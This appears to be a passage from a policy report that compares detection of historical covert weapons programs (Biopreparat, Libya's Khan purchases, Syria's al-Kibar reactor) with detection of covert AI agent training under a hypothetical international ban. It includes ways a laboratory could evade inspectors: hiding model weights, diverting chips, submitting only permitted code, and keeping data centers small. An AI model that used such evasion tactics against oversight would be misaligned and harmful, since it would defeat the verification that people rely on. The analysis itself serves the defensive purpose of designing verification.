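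Defectors' accounts also needed checking. The CIA and the Pentagon thought Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviets could produce, although visits to the plants later revealed an astonishing capacity. Davis describes intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, but Leitenberg says researchers have found no evidence of them. The main gaps in knowledge concern the military part of the program, whose three principal laboratories Russia has never opened to foreign inspectors. Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, points out that even the 921-page history by Leitenberg, Raymond Zilinskas and Jens Kuhn does not cover the work on crops and livestock.

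### Scoring the case

Historians can be too hard on the agencies. Koblentz (2009) judges that American intelligence on the Soviet program was "better than commonly understood", which seems right about whether a program existed. The scores below are based on what the agencies had concluded by the summer of 1989, just before Pasechnik defected.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Right from 1980 | After Sverdlovsk, they judged that the Soviets probably had an illegal program, though they could not prove it |
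| Purpose | Mostly wrong | They knew that it involved weapons but had not established that it was strategic or what Biopreparat's civilian institutes were for |
| Size | Wrong | They had identified at least seven military facilities in a program with 40 to 50 facilities overall |
| Location | Partly right | They suspected Sverdlovsk and other military sites but missed most of the civilian network |
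| Timing | Wrong | Biopreparat had operated for about 15 years before they understood it |

Biopreparat counts as a missed program because, although the agencies suspected a violation and said so in writing, they greatly underestimated its size and did not understand its purpose. Counting the 1980 judgement as detection would shorten the lag to about six years, but that judgement concerned one military site and left Biopreparat's cover intact.

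### Permitted and forbidden work in one AI laboratory

The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, described peaceful and military disease research as "virtually indistinguishable". The overlap between tool systems and autonomous agents is probably even greater, because a team building agents might need nothing beyond what a team building tools already has. Biopreparat, by contrast, needed some unusual equipment, and the 1991 visitors noticed test chambers and safety precautions that did not fit what they were told.

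A company permitted to offer a coding assistant that answers programmers' questions would have good reason to test it on thousands of automatically scored programming tasks. The same tasks could train an agent to write, run and correct code for hours, so an inspector would learn little from seeing them. The evidence would be in the training logs and in the software that lets the model continue without a person's approval.

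The forbidden share of the work could also be much smaller at an AI company than at Biopreparat's sites, where weapons took up most of the activity and civilian products were the sideline. A company with 100,000 H100s could give 5 percent of them, or 5,000 chips, to a covert project. At the rate assumed earlier, about 2,900 would be enough to perform 10^25 operations in 100 days. The company's customers, revenue and power bills would all be genuine, and its size would not look suspicious.

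Announced visits would be even less useful than they were in 1991. An AI laboratory could move its model weights before the inspectors arrived, whereas Soviet staff could not easily remove the dents from a steel door.

An AI agreement could avoid the biological treaty's worst weakness by stationing inspectors permanently in declared laboratories. As a precedent, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also screen a laboratory's code for forbidden work, but Scher notes that inspectors would need to ensure that the right code is reviewed every time. A dishonest laboratory could submit the coding assistant's software and leave out the agent's.

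Accidents might help reveal secret projects, as they did at Sverdlovsk. A covert agent that broke into another organization's computers could leave traces that outsiders could study. But the government responsible could blame ordinary criminals, as Moscow blamed tainted meat, and independent experts might find this plausible. Investigators settled the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak with autopsy slides and local interviews, which they got only after the government changed.

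Scientific papers would probably be a weaker clue to secret AI projects than they were to Soviet weapons work in the 1980s. Serguei Popov, another scientist who left the Soviet program, took the poor quality of former colleagues' later papers as a sign that secrecy had returned. Leading AI companies already leave much of their best work unpublished for commercial reasons, so a lack of papers from a laboratory is little evidence of a secret project.

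### The number of people who could talk

Pasechnik did more to expose Biopreparat than any satellite, so the number of people who know about a project matters a great deal. Scher puts the number of frontier AI researchers in the tens of thousands, though estimates run from thousands, if you count only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if you count all software engineers and AI chip company employees. The Soviet biological program, with 65,000 staff, may therefore have employed more people than can now advance frontier AI worldwide.

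A covert agent project would be far smaller. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls this guess speculative. If 30,000 people did such work before the ban and their number fell in proportion to effort, 300 to 3,000 would continue, possibly spread over several projects and countries. A government that protected its own researchers from prosecution could keep more of them.

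Total staff is also a poor measure of how many people could expose a program. Most of the 65,000 people in the Soviet program could have described only their own laboratory and perhaps what they suspected about a neighboring one. In Biopreparat's first fifteen years, only one high-level insider escaped and explained its purpose.

The chance of disclosure rises with the number of people who understand a project's purpose. Suppose a project lasts three years and each of these people independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − 0.999^(3*n*).

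| People who understand the purpose | Chance of a disclosure in three years |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 3% |

The 1-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the Soviet rate may have been much lower. If 1,000 people understood Biopreparat's purpose throughout its first fifteen years and one defected, each person had a 1 in 15,000 chance of defecting per year. At that rate, a project with 1,000 informed people would have only about an 18 percent chance of disclosure in three years. People's decisions are also not really independent, since the same travel ban or fear of prison can silence everyone at once.

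Governments could try to get more insiders to come forward. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families, which would address one of the fears that kept Soviet scientists quiet, and cash rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. AI researchers change employers and countries much more freely than Soviet biologists could, so they may be easier to reach, though a government that wanted to keep a project secret would presumably restrict their travel.

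Automated research would make disclosure less likely because fewer people would need to know about a project. Scher expects that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it. If the number of informed people a project needed fell from 1,000 to 50, the chance of disclosure in the example would fall from 95 to 14 percent. It would probably fall further, because the government could pick the 50 people it trusted most. Electricians, guards and purchasing staff would still know about the building, but, like Biopreparat's new recruits, they might not know what it was for.

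Two things partly offset this difficulty. Automated research produces detailed logs, so a single insider could copy a fairly complete record of the project, whereas Pasechnik had to describe Biopreparat over months of debriefing. Scher also points out that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than close monitoring of people, which would help in declared laboratories. An agency would probably need a different kind of lead, such as a suspicious purchase of chips, to find an undeclared laboratory where ten staff know about the project.

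## Following purchases from suppliers: Libya and the Khan network

A secret project can keep its staff small, but it still has to buy whatever it can't make, and an intelligence agency may find the sellers easier to watch than the buyer. Libya bought most of its nuclear weapons program abroad. British and American intelligence officers infiltrated the Khan network, which supplied the program, and helped to stop one shipment. They used what they knew to press Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, to give the program up.

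### Khan's customers

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a company that was helping to build a uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands. He obtained Dutch and German centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan in 1976. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. One machine separates very little uranium, so a bomb program links hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades.

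Khan built a network of foreign suppliers for Pakistan's program and later used it to sell the same technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In the mid-1990s his associate B. S. A. Tahir, a businessman in Dubai, sent two containers of used centrifuge units to Iran. According to the Malaysian police, the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

The network split its work among many firms. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that investigators had identified about half a dozen key workshops, the best known in Malaysia, and that the network chose a workshop according to the component it needed. Suppliers in 13 countries contributed to Libya's order.

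The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives the fullest public history of that order. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the people and industry to use it. Libya bought drawings and some components in 1991, but after the UN imposed an embargo in 1992, much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya tried again in 1995, and by 1997 it had 20 assembled centrifuges of an older type and parts for 200 more. After receiving two samples of a better model in September 2000, it ordered 5,000 of them and then raised the order to 10,000. The network also supplied about two metric tons of uranium gas, a machine workshop and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon.

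### Inside the network

During the 1990s British intelligence picked up occasional clues that Khan was discussing sales. In early 2000 it realized that the clues all concerned one international business. By April the Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's main assessments, had reported that enrichment equipment was going to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. American agencies learned of the Libyan shipments at about the same time. By July 2002 the committee had concluded that Khan's network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program.

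The agencies have never fully explained how they got inside the Khan network. In 2004 George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, spoke of spies who had penetrated it over several years, and *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, refers to moles inside it. Officers also identified the network's banks and shipping companies, so they could check what human sources told them against the movement of money and goods.

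The agencies could have acted in 2000 but chose to keep watching. Tenet argued that the network would recover if they closed only part of it, and officials also wanted to know who else was buying. In the meantime, Khan kept delivering. Parts for Libya's better centrifuges began to arrive in large quantities only in December 2002, more than two years after the agencies understood what he was doing.

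### The seizure of the BBC China

Libya had opened talks months before it lost a shipment. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with nine former officials, describes how Gaddafi's son Saif and Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached the British. A British intelligence officer took their message to Washington in March 2003, just as the Iraq war began. Steve Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met the Libyans in April, May and August. Kusa made clear that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed, but the Libyans would not agree to verification. In September Gaddafi told Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file". He grew angry at the mention of inspections, then conceded that "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

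Meanwhile, the agencies were following centrifuge parts from the Malaysian workshop to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was heading for Libya. With German and Italian consent, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto on 3 October. Officials there removed five containers of parts that the cargo list described as used machine parts.

Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They answered that the people who had arranged the shipment knew nothing about the talks. They also agreed to a visit by British and American experts, which began on 19 October. As RUSI points out, Britain and the United States could use the cargo to show how much they knew without exposing some of their sources.

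The Libyans still held back during the October visit, particularly on nuclear matters, so Kappes returned in late November with more evidence. In December they admitted that they had a nuclear weapons program and Khan's weapon design. Libya publicly renounced its weapons on 19 December 2003.

The authorities who seized the BBC China and searched it in Taranto missed one shipment of centrifuge components, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA finding quoted in a Reuters report in Dawn. The agencies learned of the shipment because Libya, which was by then cooperating, reported it.

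### Before and after December 2003

Because Libya then opened its sites, outsiders could compare the agencies' earlier judgements with what was there.

| Subject | What analysts believed before the disclosure | What Libya declared or inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge equipment | Khan was supplying it on a large scale | Confirmed |
| Earliest date for a weapon | 2007 | Unrealistic; Libya had never completed a cascade |
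| Mustard agent | At most about 100 metric tons | About 24 metric tons |
| Chemical bombs | About 1,000 | More than 3,500 unfilled munitions |
| Biological weapons | Probably at least a small research effort | No evidence of a current program |

Press reports at the time gave a different impression. The Los Angeles Times (2003) quoted a senior White House adviser who called the nuclear program "much further advanced" than anticipated. CNN's *Libya's Nuclear Program Farther Along Than Publically Thought* (2003) reported a narrower claim by intelligence officials that enrichment was farther along than "publicly known". David Albright, a former weapons inspector, called the case a "major intelligence failure" in a report carried by Zawya (2004), and a senior American official replied that Washington had known about Libya's efforts.

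The official had the stronger argument. The agencies' main nuclear error was to overestimate Libya's program. A 1999 National Intelligence Estimate had given 2015 as the earliest date for a Libyan weapon, partly because analysts considered Libya inept. When they learned about the purchases, they moved the date to 2007. But Libya had received no rotating parts for its better centrifuges, and much of what it had bought was still in shipping crates. The analysts had counted what Libya owned and given too little thought to whether it could make the equipment work. The adviser's surprise is understandable, since very few people in Washington had known about either Khan or the talks.

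### Why Gaddafi gave up the program

The White House quickly credited the Iraq war. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told The Washington Times (2004) that Gaddafi decided to disclose his weapons programs once President Bush had made his position "really dangerous". The timing gives this some support, since the Libyan message reached Washington as the invasion began. American forces captured Saddam Hussein three days before the last round of talks, and Robert Joseph, who led the American side, sensed that the capture weighed on the Libyans.

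But Gaddafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s. In 1999 Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Gaddafi still wanted foreign investment in Libya's decrepit oil industry and an end to American sanctions. Before the approach, some of the CIA's political analysts had suggested that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step. The nuclear program had also progressed slowly, so he had less to lose by giving it up.

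None of this explains why centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya in October 2003. Gaddafi may have thought he could have both Western investment and a weapons program, but the intelligence made this much harder to believe. American officials told Fox News that the Libyans were surprised at how much the CIA knew and then provided much more information.

Sanctions, diplomacy and probably the war led Gaddafi to negotiate, while exposure had more influence on how much he then revealed. Even this may overstate the effect of the seizure, because he had already hinted in September that he would accept visits. Libya was also weak and wanted something only the West could give it, so similar evidence about a covert agent project would put less pressure on a major power.

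### The munitions Libya kept

After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, Libya's interim government announced that it had found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent. Gaddafi had declared only empty munitions and agent stored in bulk.

Western experts had missed the filled munitions even though Libya was, by most accounts, a cooperative host. Donald Mahley, who led the American removal work, recalled that his teams got what they asked for in the overwhelming majority of cases, but to find the munitions this way, they would have had to know to ask about them. Analysts had thought that Libya might have made four times as much mustard agent as it declared. That was a reason to keep looking, but the estimate could just as easily have been too high.

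A government that admitted to a covert agent project could similarly surrender its chips and keep a copy of the trained model. A model's weights fit on a few storage drives and would be far easier to hide than several hundred munitions. The IAEA faced a version of this problem with Khan's network, because members held sensitive information, including weapon design material, as computer files and the agency could not establish who had copies.

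### Scoring the case

The scores are for September 2003, just before the seizure, and apply to the nuclear program.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Right | Both countries' agencies knew by 2000 that Libya was buying centrifuge equipment |
| Purpose | Right | They judged that Libya wanted a nuclear weapon |
| Size | Mostly right | They had a fairly accurate picture of the equipment but overestimated what Libya could do with it |
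| Location | Unclear | Official accounts describe the supply chain in detail but say little about which nuclear sites in Libya the agencies had found |
| Timing | Right | They knew years before Libya could have built a bomb, although their forecast of 2007 was too early |

The detection lag was about five years, counting from Libya's 1995 decision to revive its nuclear program. It would be roughly 15 years if counted from the mid-1980s, when Libya says it began to aim for a weapon, but the earlier work produced little. The belief that Libya had an active biological weapons program was probably a false alarm. A Libyan official said Gaddafi had canceled that program before 1993, and inspectors could neither confirm nor refute this.

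Libya may make following purchases from suppliers look more effective than it usually is. Governments could discuss the case openly because it had ended in disclosure, but a network that nobody penetrated would leave no success story or official review.

The agencies did less well against Khan himself. Alex Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War, notes in Good Authority that British and American intelligence watched Khan when he was buying for Pakistan and still underestimated Pakistan's progress. He also found that agencies generally judged programs that relied on imports less accurately. A list of purchases doesn't show how good the buyer's engineers are. Although the agencies knew a lot about purchases in both countries, they overestimated Libya's progress toward a bomb and underestimated Pakistan's.

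The agencies also did not trace everything Khan sold. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, describes how Libya ordered centrifuge parts that never arrived, which led American and British officials to suspect that Khan had an unknown fourth customer. In 2008, the IAEA had still not confirmed where Libya's uranium gas came from.

### The trade in AI chips

Advanced chips are the nearest AI counterpart to centrifuge parts. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have responded by using front companies and shipping through third countries, much as Khan's suppliers did. The smuggled chips may well be used for ordinary commercial work, but the trade is a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a market that its participants want to hide.

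Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing power.

Less than half of that median comes from identifiable cases. Indictments and news investigations describe diverted or missing chips worth nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about nine-tenths of the itemized total:

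- **Supermicro:** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server manufacturer of diverting $2.5 billion in servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, although other passages imply at least half of the total.
- **Megaspeed:** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

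Epoch AI infers the rest by assuming that investigators have detected about 25 percent of the diverted chips. It allows for a range of 10 to 80 percent, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of total smuggling based on the same cases is eight times as high at 10 percent detection as at 80 percent. As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese gray market by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

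This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods give very wide ranges. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank) and the newsletter ChinaTalk are also broadly similar, but they are not independent checks. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for the gray market.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips in public records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. That sum would buy about 540 H100s at $25,000 each. C4ADS also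 found possible ties to China in Megaspeed's ownership, but the company's $4.6 billion of imports is the total for all its Nvidia hardware, not an estimate of how much was smuggled.

C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It found hundreds of chips in public records, but by Epoch AI's estimate the trade probably involved hundreds of thousands. An intelligence service with a source among the brokers should find more, but it would need to find far more to detect one project. Epoch AI's median estimate exceeds the total in the alleged cases by about 360,000 H100-equivalents, enough to equip more than 120 projects with 2,900 H100s each, the number assumed earlier for a training run of 10^25 operations.

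### What a chip purchase reveals

Supplier tracking can show who received chips, how many and when. A chip purchase is better evidence of capability than Libya's purchases of centrifuge parts were, because an AI chip can be used soon after delivery, while the parts were useless without rotors and skilled engineers. The chip buyer still needs power, networking and people who can train models.

It also makes waiting riskier. The agencies could let Khan deliver for three years because Libya was making slow progress. A buyer of 3,000 chips might finish training an AI agent while an agency was still mapping the rest of the smuggling ring.

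Chips are much worse evidence of purpose than centrifuge parts. The thousands of centrifuge parts on a ship to Libya were close to proof of a secret enrichment program, but a container of smuggled H100s would prove only that somebody had broken an export rule. The buyer could be training a banned agent, running a permitted chatbot or renting out the chips to other companies. An agency would have to find the building where the chips were installed before it could look at the logs or recruit an insider.

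A project could also avoid buying anything suspicious by renting computing power abroad or using chips that its government already owned legally. Epoch AI leaves rented computing power out of its estimate because American rules at the time generally allowed Chinese companies to rent it abroad. Libya needed Khan because it could not make centrifuges. American companies can buy advanced chips openly and China makes some of its own, so the United States and China, the two countries best placed to run a large covert agent project, have the least need for a smuggler whom a foreign agency could recruit.

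## Identifying a hidden site: Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

An agency that learns what a country is buying still has to find the building where the purchases end up. Often it is looking for an undeclared site, one that a state did not report even though an agreement required it to. In Syria, American analysts spotted the right building on satellite images but could not tell what it was. They recognized it as a nuclear reactor in the spring of 2007, when they saw photographs taken inside it. By August the reactor was almost ready to run.

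### A suspicion without an address

Most public information about the search comes from the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of unnamed officials explaining the case to reporters on 24 April 2008. They were defending their own agencies' judgement and left out anything that might expose a source. Later findings by the IAEA support what they said about the reactor itself.

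The officials thought that nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea had probably begun as early as 1997. Their agencies had not understood this at the time and could make sense of older reports only after new information arrived in 2001. Senior staff from Yongbyon, North Korea's plutonium complex, had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an unnamed site in Syria.

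By 2003 American analysts had judged that the contacts were probably nuclear because of who was taking part, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 the agencies received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor, a desert region in eastern Syria.

### A building nobody could explain

Following that lead, analysts searched satellite images of the region and found a large building near the Euphrates, close to a place they called al-Kibar. The building had none of the features they expected of a reactor, such as a heavy electricity supply, large ventilation equipment or a visible cooling system.

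Syria took care to hide the reactor. The building stood in a canyon, behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below. After finishing the main hall, builders added thin outer walls and a light roof that disguised an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor. A good satellite photograph from before that change might have revealed the building's purpose, but the only high-quality image in the archive showed the exterior complete. Until 2005, the agencies had no particular reason to look at that canyon.

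### The photographs from inside

In the spring of 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs, taken with handheld cameras, showing the inside and outside of the building at several stages of construction. The officials refused to say who had obtained them. Press accounts have since credited the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with obtaining them.

The photographs showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel before workers installed it, and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods. Both matched the design of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, which runs on natural uranium and is good at making plutonium. Only North Korea had built a reactor of this type in the previous 35 years.

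Photographs of a reactor could have been taken anywhere, so analysts had to match them to the building in the desert. They worked from a crawlspace in one interior photograph to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, then found the same window and duct on the satellite image. Neither the handheld photographs nor the satellite image would have been enough alone, but the handheld photographs changed the judgement. Outside experts also saw them as the turning point. Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to news of the photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence." "BoE" stands for "Box on the Euphrates", the blog's nickname for the building.

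The satellite images became more useful once analysts knew what they were looking at. The analysts could see that pipes running up the canyon would carry river water to an underground tank, and that the site lacked the fuel storage and turbines of an oil-fired power plant. They could also follow the final stages of construction. By early August 2007 Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house, and no work visible from outside remained. The officials believed the reactor could start at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely.

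Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. In October, Syria blew up the remains, briefly exposing the concrete core, and then buried the site. President Bashar al-Assad said it had been "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*.

### Four judgements and three confidence levels

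Before the strike, the agencies had given President George W. Bush four judgements and rated each one separately.

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High |
| North Korea and Syria are cooperating on nuclear activities | High |
| North Korea is helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The reactor is meant to supply a weapons program | Low |

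The officials said they had since become more confident of North Korea's role at the site, partly because a senior North Korean delegation visited Syria shortly after the attack. Their confidence that the site was meant for weapons had not changed.

The low rating puzzled the reporters, because the officials plainly believed that the reactor was for weapons. Analysts had concluded this by elimination. The reactor had no power lines, so it could not supply electricity, and it suited research less well than facilities Syria already had. That left making plutonium, and they could think of no reason for Syria to want plutonium except a bomb. But they had not found a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, or any work on a weapon. When a reporter asked where Syria would get its uranium, the officials had nothing they could share.

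One official insisted that the ratings showed how much evidence lay behind each judgement, and did not mean "more or less sure". This is close to the formal definition of a confidence level, but the distinction is hard for readers to keep in mind. A president deciding whether to bomb another country has good reason to care both how much evidence there is and how sure the analysts are.

According to Arab News, Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that Israel bombed the reactor after failing to persuade his administration to do so. In the memoir, Bush links his refusal to the low rating. He recalls telling Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies stood up and said it had a weapons program. His administration preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force. The rating was probably not his only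 reason for caution, since he had already gone to war in Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

Bush took the low rating to mean that the agencies would not stand behind the judgement, although they had told him they believed it. This seems reasonable when deciding whether to bomb, because thin evidence is a reason to hold back even when the conclusion is probably right. But the low rating would have been a poor reason not to demand an inspection.

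On the day of the briefing, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) put the same judgement more firmly. It said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes but gave no confidence rating, so readers could not tell from it that the agencies considered this their weakest claim.

### What inspectors confirmed by 2026

Syria let IAEA inspectors visit al-Kibar once, in June 2008, and then stopped cooperating. In 2011 the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (UN News, *Syria 'very likely' had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011). By the time the IAEA's governing board found Syria in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council, the building had been gone for almost four years.

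The missing fuel turned up after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government gave inspectors unrestricted access and, in July 2026, told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, described having to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons in fuel rods. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) adds that the IAEA confirmed the reactor and an undeclared plant in Syria that had made its fuel.

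The IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The American analysts of 2007 were therefore right to suspect that the program included more than they could see. But this is evidence of a plan rather than a working plant, and Grossi still says that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".

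Intelligence services may have found the fuel before the inspectors did. Israeli officials told Axios that they had been watching the storage site, which they called Site 99, for two years (*Scoop*, 2026). Even so, they would have started about 17 years after the strike.

### Scoring the case

The photographs changed the American agencies' performance so much that the case needs two sets of scores.

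| Question | Before the photographs, early 2007 | Before the strike, September 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Partly right: they suspected a joint nuclear project | Right |
| Purpose | Unclear: they did not know what the project was | Probably right, with low confidence |
| Size | Unknown | Partly right: they knew the reactor's size but had not identified the fuel plant |
| Location | Partly right: they had found the building but not recognized it | Right for the reactor; they had apparently not found the fuel |
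| Timing | Wrong: Syria had nearly finished building | Right, but only just |

Al-Kibar counts as a program that the agencies found, about six years after construction began. The photographs came only four or five months before Syria could have started the reactor. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, quotes Grossi calling the reactor "almost completed".

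A bomb would have taken longer, because Syria still had to run the reactor and then extract the plutonium. But bombing a running reactor could have scattered radioactive material, so the chance to strike without that risk would have ended when the reactor started, well before Syria could have had a weapon. If the photographs had arrived six months later, Israel might have had to choose between taking that risk and leaving the reactor running.

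### Detecting data centers of different sizes

The closest AI counterpart to al-Kibar is an undeclared data center. Both must get rid of a lot of heat, and cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other large buildings.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, ask how small a data center has to be before monitors can no longer find it. The table gives their estimates for four sizes.

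| H100-equivalents | Power | What shows from outside | If nobody tries to hide it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | Mostly detectable | Monitors could easily miss it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Hard to detect | Harder still |
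| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container | Nothing distinctive to see | Nothing distinctive to see |

The sharp change at about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from cooling. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts. A data center of that size needs a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, just 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A data center a tenth of the size can use the same cooling equipment as a supermarket.

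The evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one image classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public research. They give no probabilities, so "mostly detectable" could cover a wide range.

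Al-Kibar is a reason to take the table's last column seriously. It resembled the Yongbyon reactor, which produces roughly 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as a data center with 20,000 H100s. A facility that size is visible by the table's standards, but analysts who had a picture of the building did not recognize its cooling system until they had other evidence.

As discussed earlier, a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations would need about 29,000 H100s, and one of 10^25 operations would need about 2,900. Satellites should find a data center large enough for the bigger run if nobody hides it, but they would probably miss one just large enough for the smaller run.

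Electricity records would be of limited help, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw power steadily day and night, as data centers do, and the United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that about 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. About 1,300 to 30,000 could draw more than 1 megawatt. An agreement requiring governments to declare their data centers would shorten the list of suspects, but factories and hospitals would remain on it.

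### Counting chips and finding where they are

Monitors could also try to account for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in Epoch AI's category for China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them small companies that investigators could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a thorough effort would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

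Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. The data centers that Epoch AI has located hold only 15 percent of the total, or about 3 million chips. The project looked only for very large sites, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden, but much of the work of locating chips would remain when an agreement took effect. Owner records would also be of little help in finding chips that a government had bought legally and then moved to a secret building.

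Epoch AI found its sites by much the same sequence of steps as the analysts who searched Deir ez-Zor. It used public sources to work out where to look, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. A covert project would not publish permits, so Epoch AI's results are weak evidence of how often such a search would find one.

### What satellite studies could establish

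The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests how much an analyst can learn from commercial images of two data centers, one under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI operates in Memphis, Tennessee. The author had worked on Epoch AI's project and used its data, so the two efforts are not independent.

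Images with a resolution of 50 centimeters were sharp enough to show substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers. An analyst could tell a data hall from a warehouse by its surroundings, because warehouses have loading bays and trucks. A series of images also showed the pace of construction, which did not always match what the companies had announced. Monitors could therefore use such images to check a building schedule declared under an agreement without relying on the owner's word.

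Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the data center industry, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a data center, their type or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites cannot see the hardware but thinks analysts can still roughly estimate a site's capacity. Its methods are meant for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no obvious outward signs. Visible features also vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators may put substations indoors because of the heat.

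A data center can also be built much faster than a reactor. Syria spent about six years on its reactor, whereas xAI says it took 122 days to get the first part of Colossus running in a former appliance factory. Monitors who checked a region once a year could miss the whole project, from the arrival of the first chips to the end of a 100-day training run.

### Why a location does not reveal agent training

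Once analysts knew al-Kibar's reactor design, they could rule out electricity generation and research as its purpose. A data center's hardware doesn't reveal its purpose in this way, because the same chips can be used to train an agent, train a tool system, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather.

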